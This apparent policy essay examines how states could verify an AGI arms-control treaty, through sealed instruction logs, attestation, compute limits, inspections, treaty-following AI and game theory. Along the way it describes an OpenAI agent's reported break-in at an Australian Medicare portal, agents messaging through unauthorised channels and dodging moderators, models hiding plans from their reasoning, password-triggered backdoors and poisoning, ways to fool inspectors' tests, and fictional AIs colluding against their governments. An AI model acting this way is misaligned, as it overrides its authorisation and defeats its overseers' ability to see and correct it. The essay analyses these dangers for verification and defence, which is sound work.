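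Some human witnesses would remain, such as the technicians, electricians and guards who work at data centres, at least until robots replace them. They can report an unregistered building or a sudden surge of activity, but they have no reason to know what the AGI is working on. The people most likely to know are the controller, the few aides who pass on instructions, and anyone who must act on the result, such as a commander who receives an attack plan. An operation carried out entirely over computer networks might not need a commander.

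A treaty could deliberately create more witnesses. It might require two officials from different ministries to approve any AGI task involving foreign computers, and give inspectors the right to interview both. It could also require the posts to rotate, because twenty people who had each held a post would be a far better source than two who kept it for life. These rules would slow work and let more people learn legitimate secrets, and a controller could avoid them by giving the order through another terminal.

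Inspectors could question the AGI itself, but if its controller has told it to deny everything, its denial is worth nothing.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how little the victim of an AI agent may be able to learn without help from the agent's controller. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

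OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for nearly 36 hours. Australian staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and three days later they were still searching their logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI hadn't mentioned.

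Those logs could show what the agent did to the server but not what anyone had asked it to do. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend". That is probably true, since OpenAI had little to gain from aggregate health statistics, but the evidence for it was on OpenAI's computers. If a government had ordered its AGI to test how easily it could enter Australian systems, the portal's logs might have looked the same.

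Several explanations fit a break-in of this kind.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The controller ordered it | The instruction |
| The agent thought it would please its controller | The instruction and a record of the agent's reasoning |
| The agent malfunctioned | The same, plus similar behaviour when investigators repeat the task |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Hostile text among the material the agent had read |
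| The agent mistook a real target for an exercise | The plan and settings of the exercise |

The last explanation has a precedent, although it sounds like an excuse. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a security test in which the invented target happened to share its name with a real website. The testers had also mistakenly left the system connected to the internet, so the model attacked the real site.

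Nearly all the evidence in the table belongs to the controller or its contractors, though outsiders can sometimes work around this. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. Researchers noticed that the activity stopped soon after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site, and inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. That is a reasonable inference about what the company knew, but it doesn't show what the company had told the agents to do.

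Malfunctions are now common enough that a guilty government could plausibly blame one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which agents acted against the company's intentions. At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without the company's email. He added that others might do such things intentionally.

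An early confession is more convincing than a late one. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a break-in was deliberate. If it finds the break-in itself and then receives an apology, it learns little, because a guilty state would probably apologise too. If innocent states apologise 90 per cent of the time and guilty ones 80 per cent, the chance falls only to 18 per cent. If the controller instead reports the break-in before the victim notices, and innocent states do this 50 per cent of the time and guilty ones 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a treaty should require states to report their agents' misconduct quickly. OpenAI's email was late, but it reached Australia before anyone there knew that something was wrong.

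### Sealed logs of instructions

An instruction to an AI has to enter a computer, which can record it, whereas a minister can speak to a general in private and leave no record. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and a treaty could ensure that it does.

The data centre would record each instruction as it arrived, along with the time and a random number, and immediately send inspectors a fingerprint of the record. Instructions are short, so without the random number a rival could fingerprint thousands of likely orders and look for a match. Each fingerprint would also incorporate the previous one, so if someone removed or changed an old entry, the later fingerprints would no longer match. The operator would keep the text sealed until inspectors had grounds to open part of it.

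Such a log would be most useful after an incident. If Australia and OpenAI had been rival states under a treaty, inspectors could have read the entries for 18 and 19 June to see what the agent was supposed to be doing. The treaty would have to prevent the suspected state from deciding which entries are relevant. According to Fortune, when OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, it set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the break-in.

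Finding an unlawful order before anything has happened is much harder. Random checks work for chips because a training run occupies many of them for a long time, but an order can do its damage after being given just once. If an AGI receives a billion instructions in a year and one is unlawful, inspectors who open a million at random have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

Another AI would have to read all the instructions the obedient AI had received. OpenAI's review of its own records gives an idea of the work involved. The company is using about 7,000 chips to help it examine 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It also has full access and no rival's secrets to protect. To protect the inspected state's secrets, an inspector's AI would have to work inside a sealed computer and report only suspicious entries. If it read a billion instructions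 a year and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a year.

A controller who expects inspectors to read the log can also keep incriminating instructions out of it. "Begin the autumn maintenance plan" could refer to a plan agreed earlier on a machine that keeps no log. Or the controller could name a goal and leave the method unstated, as participants did with the dial in the cheating experiments. Even an honest order may be ambiguous, since a request to find flaws in a widely used banking program could serve defence, attack or both.

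Agents may also pass instructions to one another outside the log. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models in the July attack communicated through unauthorised channels. On the German wiki, when moderators started deleting the agents' pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. A log therefore has to cover everything an agent reads and writes, which makes it larger and more revealing. It also has to cover every copy of the AGI, since a stolen or hidden copy on unregistered chips would have no log.

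### Proving which instructions were in force

Developers usually give a model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any request. A treaty could require every government AGI to run with an agreed prompt, for example one that forbids it from entering foreign computers without permission. A chip with suitable security features could then sign a statement that a specific model produced a specific answer with that prompt in place. This process, called attestation, would let inspectors check the prompt without reading the rest of the conversation.

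Parts of this are close to practical. *Beyond Training* rates attested inference as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a requirement for it within two or three years. Google and Amazon already rent out sealed computing environments, but not as part of their standard services for running AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such feature.

Attestation can prove that a prohibition was in the prompt, but not that the model followed it. Köbis and colleagues tested warnings on their four models, either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest in the die game with every warning. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the warning was an explicit ban at the end of the user's message. This is a problem for a treaty because the controller writes the user's message. An obedient AGI might well let its controller's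 latest instruction override a standing prohibition, so inspectors would need proof that nothing later in the conversation had done so.

An agent's abilities also depend on its tools, such as a web browser or a program for scanning networks. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent can acquire new tools without anyone noticing, even when its hardware proves which code ran. It proposes certificates that include a fingerprint of each agent's list of skills. It also describes a way to prove which model gave an answer, as FlashProve does, while keeping the question and answer secret, so the proof wouldn't help an inspector decide whether the question was lawful.

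### Rationing the computing power

A treaty could instead limit how much computing a state may use to run its AGI. Inspectors would subtract the verified work from the total, as they would when looking for hidden training. They wouldn't need to understand the AGI's instructions.

The protection this gives depends on how precise the accounts are. If each chip produces 200 tokens a second, in line with the cautious estimate for the 16-chip cluster, and planning a successful attack takes a trillion tokens, a data centre with 10,000 chips could do the planning in about six days. Nobody knows how many tokens the planning would take. If inspectors can account for all but 1 per cent of the data centre's work, the controller has 100 chips to spare, and the same job takes about nineteen months. If the job needs only ten billion tokens, those 100 chips finish it in about six days.

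Power sensors are too imprecise to rule out that last case. Baker and colleagues think staff interviews and whistleblowers would also be unreliable, because small-scale use needs so few people. They see more promise in security features inside chips and in network taps. A state might use these to keep its AGI's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. Inspectors could then, in principle, detect every use, however small. The scheme would have to begin before anyone made an unprotected copy of the weights.

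### Testing how the AI behaves

Inspectors could also test an AGI by giving it unlawful orders. This is almost pointless if the AGI is fully obedient, because it will comply, and that doesn't show what its controller will order it to do later. Such tests are more useful when a state claims that its AGI refuses certain orders.

The state could cheat on such a test by having the AGI refuse only when an inspector is asking. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might recognise tests by their wording or the network address they come from, though they think this may be difficult. Inspectors can make it harder by copying the style of real government work and hiding their tests among genuine requests.

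A state could train its AGI to refuse every attack unless the order contains a secret password of six particular words. If the words come from a list of 2,000, there are 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences, and an inspector testing a million a second would need about two million years to try them all. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the training that taught the AGI its password, provided the training records were complete.

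Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to deceive the inspectors might appear there. But a controller could order an obedient AGI to leave its real purpose out of the written reasoning or to express it in code. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might agree to limit agents' ability to reason or communicate in hidden ways. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to show that an innocent-looking passage had a second meaning, and an AGI could be much better at hiding such meanings than inspectors are at finding them.

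Another weakness of these tests is that a controller could deceive the AGI. The model that attacked a real website believed it was taking part in an exercise. An AGI that sincerely refuses to attack another country might pass every test and still attack if its controller convinced it that the rival's power grid was a practice copy.

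## Building AI that refuses orders to break the treaty

A fully obedient AI would carry out any order, so inspectors would have to find out what its controller told it to do. States could instead build AI that refuses unlawful orders. A state could then keep most of its instructions secret, but it would have to convince its rivals that its AI really does refuse such orders.

### A contract between two AI developers

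Cullen O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* (2022) introduces the problem with two companies, X and Y, that are leading the race to AGI. They consider a deal under which both adopt agreed safety measures and then share the profits. X worries that once there are profits to share, Y's AGI agent will try to avoid sharing them. If the agent's objective is to raise the value of Y's shares, it could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y, so X would have trouble claiming its share even if it discovered the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X therefore has good reason not to sign, even if Y's managers are honest.

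O'Keefe proposes six contract terms.

| Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every advanced agent that either company trains, uses, deploys or benefits from must follow the law | Y profiting from a lawless agent that it doesn't own |
| A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, may examine the agents and their development | False claims about the agents, and spying by X |
| Each advanced agent has instructions to assume that the agreement binds it | An agent reasoning that only the companies signed |
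| Both companies make all their agents give full effect to the agreement | Evasion through less advanced agents |
| In a dispute, neither company uses AI unless the other has free and equal access to it | Victory for whichever side has the better AI lawyer |
| Ambiguities count in favour of tighter limits on the agents and their owners | Loopholes |

O'Keefe thinks the result probably wouldn't be watertight but would give X much more confidence. The companies can also go to court to enforce their contract, which states usually can't do. He mentions Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia later violated.

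One reader asked whose law an AI should follow, since laws differ between countries and an AI that obeyed the law in the 1940s would have handed Jews to the Nazis. A treaty partly avoids this problem because the parties agree on one text, and their AIs need only refuse what it forbids.

### What a treaty-following AI does

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply O'Keefe's idea to states. A treaty-following AI carries out its controller's instructions except where they would breach a designated treaty. It does not need to respect the law or fear punishment, because its designers make the treaty a fixed limit on what it will do, much as some AI companies already train models to follow a written "constitution". The agent therefore checks whether the treaty permits an action. If it weighed only the expected penalty for a breach, it would break the treaty whenever that penalty was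 small enough.

The treaty has to specify which agents it covers. It could cover only agents doing certain government work, but a minister could then give a forbidden order to another department's AI. If it covered every government agent, the minister could use a private contractor. To prevent this, the treaty could require each state to regulate private agents and hold the state responsible for any agent operating from its territory. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly discuss the narrow version. With AGI, only the broad version seems worth much, because a single exempt department could plan an attack.

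An agent could run a series of checks before accepting a goal or taking an action. Suppose a treaty bars each party's AI from entering another party's power-grid controls or preparing the means to do so. One party's energy ministry tells its agent to find flaws in the software that runs its substations and build working attack tools, so that the ministry can test its defences. A rival's grid uses the same software.

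1. The agent looks for possible conflicts with the treaty. The ministry's goal is defensive, but the tools would also work on the rival's grid.
2. It finds the relevant rule and considers what the rule could mean. "Prepare the means" might cover any tool that would work against the rival, or only tools made for that purpose.
3. Since the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent consults other sources that the treaty allows. It finds a ruling by the treaty's tribunal that parties may test their own equipment if they promptly report any flaws to the manufacturer.
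4. It estimates the legal risk. It puts the chance of a breach at 40 per cent if it builds the tools for the ministry to keep, and 2 per cent if it only finds and reports the flaws. The treaty accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent.
5. It refuses to build the tools and offers to find, report and help repair the flaws.

The ministry gets most of the defensive benefit, and the rival doesn't have to read the order. But a 5 per cent limit on each action's chance of breaching the treaty can still allow a high total risk. If an agent carries out a hundred orders that each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 87 per cent. For acts that could decide a conflict, the treaty would need a much lower limit or a cap on the total risk.

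A determined ministry could also lie to the agent about which software the rival uses. Or it could divide the job so that one agent finds flaws, another writes pieces of code and a third assembles them. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might consider its own part lawful, even if it recognised that the overall result was not. To prevent this, agents would have to know how others will use their work, which governments often conceal even from their own staff.

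Another weakness is that a full legal analysis before every action would use a lot of computing power. Agents might therefore save it for cases that look doubtful and reuse earlier answers for the rest. A controller could then look for forbidden orders that seem routine.

### How the agent would read the treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the usual rules for interpreting treaties. A reader interprets the words in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning, considering their context and the treaty's purpose. The reader also considers later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, the reader can consult records of the negotiations. The convention doesn't specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no legal bar to an AI using these rules to guide its own conduct. They advise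 drafters to state the treaty's purpose explicitly, because a bare list of prohibitions makes loopholes easier to find.

Even when a treaty's purpose is clear, a sentence in it can have several defensible meanings, and a government's lawyers usually prefer the one that suits their government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would use agents that ignored their interests entirely. But if each state's agents interpreted the treaty in that state's favour, it would allow different things in different countries. O'Keefe's rule that ambiguous terms should be read as the stricter limit seems better for dangerous acts, although agents would then refuse more harmless work.

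States could also write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal of human judges to rule on hypothetical cases in advance. Every party's agents would follow the rulings. This would reduce disagreements but give the judges considerable power over what governments could do with their AI. Governments might leave if the rulings strayed too far from what they had agreed.

A state could try to manipulate the agents through the evidence they consult. A treaty's meaning depends partly on how the parties apply it, so a state could flood the internet with false accounts of the other parties' conduct. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. According to studies that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, leading chatbots later repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time.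 Agents would be safer if they accepted only authenticated records approved by all the parties.

### Who answers for the agent's acts

When an AI built to follow a treaty breaks it, the injured state needs to know who is legally responsible. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its control.

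It is less clear that these rules cover an AI. The commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that a state can't be responsible for what an AI does on its own. Maas and Olasunkanmi think it can, because people deploy the AI, instruct it, supply its computers and can switch it off. They see no need to make the AI a legal person, and doing so could let the state shift the blame onto its software.

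The simplest solution is for the treaty to make each party responsible for every AI agent it deploys. The same clause should name the agents covered. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might reason that it can do as its controller asks because treaties bind states and it is not a state.

### Can AI reason about law well enough?

In 2024, the organisers of the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented international dispute, invited two researchers to enter work by AI. According to ILSA's *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025), Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o wrote ten complete arguments for the 2025 competition, and Jessup judges assessed them anonymously. The scores ranged from average to superior, and a few were almost perfect. The judges praised the arguments' organisation and clarity but found their legal analysis weaker.

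That is a strong result for models that are now old. But in moot court an AI argues for its assigned side, while a treaty-following AI sometimes has to decide against its own controller. An AI that can argue persuasively for either side can also argue persuasively for an unlawful order.

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) found a different problem when they asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The correct way to identify these rules is to look for evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described this method correctly and gave plausible answers. But when pressed on how they had reached those answers, it turned out that they had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups. A treaty inspector who read only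 the models' description of the method would have been misled about how they reached their answers.

Newer models do better on legal tests. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while o3, a 2025 model, earned several A+ grades. GPT-5 and o3 are already more than a year old, so a lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to be the main obstacle to building an AGI that refuses orders to break a treaty.

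Exams don't test whether a model will give the correct answer when its controller wants a different one. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can teach them to agree with the user or to sound convincing without being right. Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe experiments in which developers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave. The models learned to leave those plans out of their written reasoning.

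States could test an agent on thousands of cases and approve it if every state accepted its answers, without examining its reasoning. People already assess judges largely by the consistency of their rulings, since nobody can read their minds. But a judge probably understands legal concepts much as the people who wrote the law did, and an AI may not. If it doesn't, its long record of correct answers is weaker evidence of what it will do in an unfamiliar crisis than a judge's record would be.

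### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which two AIs can fully inspect each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a solution to the one-round prisoner's dilemma that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that acts for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both players can submit a program with this rule:

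*If the other program's code is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, attack.*

In the earlier payoff table, mutual restraint gives each state 3 and mutual attack gives each 1. If State A submits this program, State B gets 3 by submitting the same one. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. Neither state can do better by changing its program, so peace is stable. This arrangement is called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always attack are also stable, so being able to read each other's code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

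A rule that accepts only exact copies is fragile, because the two programs attack each other if one programmer adds a harmless blank line. Researchers have since designed programs that can cooperate with others whose code differs from their own.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. Inspectors could find out whether one country's army is strong or weak, but they would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and its rival, thinking it weak, makes an offer that the strong country rejects. A suitable program could reveal the information only to another program already committed to a peaceful bargain, which would remove much of the conflict between transparency and security. But DiGiovanni and Clifton treat such complete transparency as an upper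 limit on cooperation, which AI systems could not reach at the time of their paper.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, explains why states may remain unable to verify an AI's commitments by inspecting its program. Even developers struggle to interpret a modern AI's weights. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still can't explain most of what its nervous system does. More capable AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be readable, but Leskelä points out that an AI could secretly start a plan before the redesign and then show inspectors a program with no trace of it.

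Tennenholtz's game also assumes that the program a player shows is the one that plays. A state could show inspectors one AI and use another.

### Proving that the agent is genuine

A state that claims to use only treaty-following AI has to prove several things, and each proof depends on some other check.

| What the state must prove | Possible evidence | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected agent is the one in use | A chip's signed statement of which model it is running | Send sensitive work to other chips |
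| Nobody has modified the agent | Regular comparison of its weights with a fingerprint of the approved version | Change its instructions or tools instead |
| No unrestricted copy exists | Complete chip records and a search for hidden sites | Run a copy on a small secret cluster |

The last of these is the hardest, because one unrestricted copy is enough. The state could make one by retraining the approved agent until it stopped refusing. The 16-chip cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. If removing the refusals took 10²¹ FLOP, the cluster would need about two days. Encrypting the weights from the start, as described earlier, could prevent this.

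Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that every agent could connect regularly to a certified server, where an independent AI would compare a random sample of the agent's legal judgements with its own. This might reveal an agent whose behaviour had changed, but an unrestricted copy would not connect to the server. They also suggest using energy readings to detect long calculations that don't appear in an agent's written reasoning.

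Upgrades make this harder because governments will want new models every few months, and inspectors will have to approve each one. The treaty could instead require current agents to ensure that their successors also follow it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the agents would need broad access to a state's networks and a great deal of authority. Most governments would refuse to grant these powers, which would be dangerous if an agent malfunctioned.

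States with treaty-following AI therefore still need to count chips and search for hidden ones, but the AI can restrict misuse to undeclared chips. If a state has a million declared chips running only approved agents and 16 hidden chips running an unrestricted copy, it has 1/62,500 as much computing power for an attack as it would if it could use the declared chips. As with rationing, how much this helps depends on how much computing power the attack needs.

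### Secret loyalties and jointly built AI

An agent can be the approved model, running unmodified on declared chips, and still secretly serve someone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group could use such secret loyalties to seize power within a country. In a treaty between states, the obvious party to suspect is the AI's developer. If an American company supplied treaty-following agents to both the United States and China, China would worry that the agents applied the treaty more strictly to Chinese orders, or stopped following it when they received a hidden signal.

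Someone other than the builder could also plant a loyalty in a model. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research showing that attackers can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data, however large the dataset, and that larger models are more vulnerable. A model may also pick up another model's preferences from text that contains no visible trace of them. Tests would probably miss a loyalty that only a secret password would activate, so inspectors would again depend on complete training records.

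The parties could build the AI together. Leskelä imagines several AI systems that can't judge one another's honesty, so they jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to judge it for them. Because they would all watch its construction, none could easily bias it in secret. The arbitrator would verify promises but wouldn't punish anyone. It would be expensive because it would have to remain much more capable than the systems it judged, but they might need it mainly during an unstable early period.

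A more modest option in the same post is an agent trained for one bargaining task while the other side watches. States could train a treaty AI this way, only to approve or reject orders to each state's own AGI. Its training would be easier to follow than an AGI's, but a narrow system might not recognise an attack that a more capable AGI had disguised as routine work.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 work of fiction by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, a treaty AI that is supposed to keep the peace between the two countries. But both AIs have aims that their governments don't know about, and they design Consensus-1 to serve those aims instead. The story illustrates a gap in the case for joint construction, which protects against one dishonest builder but not against builders who collude. It is not evidence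 that this would happen, and two truly obedient AGIs would not conspire against their controllers. Still, if AGIs do most of the design work, engineers from both countries have to understand the result well enough to reject it.

### What controllers would have to accept

A treaty-following AI would not be purely obedient, because it would refuse an order the treaty forbids even if every official in its own government agreed on it. Sharing command of one AGI among several states also limits what each state can order, but the AGI still does whatever enough of them approve.

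Some refusals would be mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that endangers friendly troops by wrongly refusing to fire at a lawful target. A government would want an emergency override for such cases. If its leader could use the override alone, rivals would have to assume that the leader would use it to attack, so the AI's refusals would not reassure them. If the override needed a rival's consent, it would be useless in a crisis with that rival.

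The agent would also need a reliable way to know whether the treaty was still in force. Otherwise, a controller could get it to break the treaty by falsely claiming that the country had withdrawn. The parties could prevent this by having agents accept news of a withdrawal only from a source that all the parties had approved.

Leaders might accept these limits partly to protect themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that a government staffed largely by AIs willing to break the law would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny. A president who worries that a general or minister might turn such AIs against the government has a reason to want AIs that refuse unlawful orders. For this protection, the AIs must follow domestic law as well as the treaty, and a president who plans to break the law has the least reason to want that.

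The hardest choice is whether the AI should let its controller retrain it. Part of the case for obedient AGI is that people can stop it and correct its faults. A treaty-following AI can still accept every order to stop, because doing nothing rarely breaches a ban. But its controller might order engineers to retrain it to ignore the treaty. If the AI allows this, its restraint lasts only as long as the controller wants. If it resists, the government has an AI that fights attempts to change it, which is dangerous if its treaty training has gone wrong. It seems safer for the AI to accept retraining, and for encrypted weights, monitored chips and foreign inspectors to prevent the controller from retraining it secretly.

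## Judging and answering a breach

None of these safeguards is certain to work, so governments will sometimes suspect one another of cheating. Whether a government cheats depends partly on how soon it expects the others to find out and how it expects them to respond.

### What makes compliance pay

Unlike the players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, states that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, which can make compliance worthwhile.

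Suppose two states choose each month whether to comply with an agreement or cheat, for example by running an undeclared cluster. The payoffs are the same as before: each state gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating here falls short of a decisive attack, so both states survive to the next month.

A state usually cares less about next month's payoff than this month's, because it is impatient or because the relationship might end before then. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next month's payoff. The month after that has weight *w*², and so on. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats and then cheats forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger.

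- Complying forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).
- Cheating now is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both values by 1 − *w* shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, derives the same threshold from payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The threshold depends on how the gain from a month of cheating compares with the loss from a month of punishment, and the two are equal in both versions.

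Retaliation can't start until somebody notices the cheating. If the cheating stays hidden for *k* months, the cheater gets 5 in each of those months and 1 a month afterwards. The condition then becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Months of cheating before retaliation | Lowest weight on next month that sustains compliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A perfectly patient government would have a weight below 1 only because the relationship might end. For such a government, the condition requires at least an even chance that the relationship will outlast the hidden cheating. This is easy to meet when two states are arguing over fishing quotas, but hard when either might soon gain a permanent advantage.

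If a government cheats and wins outright before anyone catches it, it never faces retaliation. It gets 5 points every month instead of 3, so no weight *w* on the future is high enough to make compliance the better choice. A government that cares more about the future has more to gain from a permanent victory, because the extra value of winning is 2/(1 − *w*), which is 4 points when *w* is 0.5 and 20 points when *w* is 0.9.

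In most real cases, a state that cheated would be certain of neither victory nor discovery. With a weight of 0.9, if retaliation would begin after one month, a state is better off cheating when it has more than a 44 per cent chance of winning before then. If retaliation would begin after four months, the threshold falls to 24 per cent.

The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts both sides. After a breach, both states would get 3 by resuming cooperation and only 1 by continuing to punish each other, so the cheat can expect an offer to resume. Slantchev shows that shorter punishments can work too. One period of retaliation never deters cheating in his game, but two periods do if the weight is at least 0.62. Late discovery makes the necessary punishment much longer. With a weight of 0.9, two months of retaliation deter cheating that others notice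 after one month, but cheating that stays hidden for four months takes eight months to deter.

A state that waits before responding to an apparent breach is less likely to punish a partner by mistake, because late information has time to arrive. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that players who see each other's moves late can still cooperate, provided they wait long enough before responding. But waiting also gives a real cheat more time, and a state facing an AGI breakout may not be able to wait.

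### How much proof is enough

Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of being in breach, and an inspection system raises the alarm in 90 per cent of breaches and in 5 per cent of cases where there is no breach. Out of 2,000 cases, 100 are breaches and produce 90 alarms. The other 1,900 produce 95 false alarms. So 90 of the 185 alarms are genuine, and a single alarm means about a 49 per cent chance of a breach.

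A second system with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first system's. Both systems then raise the alarm in 81 of the 100 breaches and in about five of the 1,900 innocent cases, so two alarms mean a 94 per cent chance of a breach.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". That seems right for a chip's signed record and a whistleblower, which have little in common, but other layers are more closely connected. Network taps and power sensors may both rely on small secure computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could affect both. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources all draw on the same workforce, which may believe the same false rumour. An emergency repair that moves work around a data centre might set off the tap and the power sensor and alarm a technician.

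If half of the first system's false alarms also set off the second, both systems raise an alarm in about 48 innocent cases instead of five. The chance of a breach when both raise an alarm is then only 63 per cent. A treaty should therefore require inspectors to test which harmless events set off several systems at once, as well as how often each system is wrong.

The 90 per cent detection rate may also be too high. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will target the weakest part of the verification system. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly that of the weakest part.

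How certain a government needs to be before punishing a suspected breach depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If *W* is the harm from punishing an innocent state and *G* is the harm from letting a guilty one continue, punishment does less expected harm when the probability of a breach is greater than *W*/(*W* + *G*). If a mistaken air strike is four times as bad as an unanswered breach, the threshold is 80 per cent. The two connected alarms in the example would not meet that threshold, although two independent alarms would.

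AGI could reverse that ratio. A government that fears permanent defeat might consider an unanswered breach nine times as bad as a mistaken strike, which would lower the threshold to 10 per cent. A single alarm would then justify an attack, even though such alarms are wrong about half the time. To avoid this, an agreement needs responses that can stop a suspected breakout quickly but do little harm if the suspicion is false.

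### From a question to an air strike

The usual order of responses runs from the cheapest to the most dangerous.

| Response | How soon it works | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Days | Very little | The suspect lies or stalls |
| Challenge inspection | Days | Some exposed secrets | The suspect refuses or destroys evidence |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade on both sides | The suspect values AGI more than trade |
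| Loss of chip supply | Months or years | Lost computing power and sales | The suspect's existing chips keep working |
| Sabotage or force | Hours to weeks | Possibly a war | Copies survive, or the suspect strikes back |

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a state that suspects another of a breach notifies that state and the executive council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

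Consultation has worked in arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States and Russia settled their disputes over the first START treaty through diplomacy and a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts. Both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and that probably mattered more than the commission's procedures.

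If an explanation doesn't settle the matter, the MIRI draft's next step is a challenge inspection. Once the council approves one, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

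A state probably could not secretly move thousands of chips within twenty-four hours, but a technician could take only seconds to delete the files or encryption keys needed to establish what those chips were doing. The inspection would therefore be much more likely to reveal an undeclared data centre than the orders a declared one had carried out.

Baker and colleagues suggest several steps that inspectors could take between questioning a state and penalizing it. They could increase random checks at the suspected site or interview more of its staff. If that failed, they could ask for more revealing tests and eventually read some of the suspect's code. In an emergency, they could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Such a shutdown comes closest to the quick, reversible response that an AGI agreement needs. But it would be expensive if the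 state were innocent, and it wouldn't stop anything running on hidden chips.

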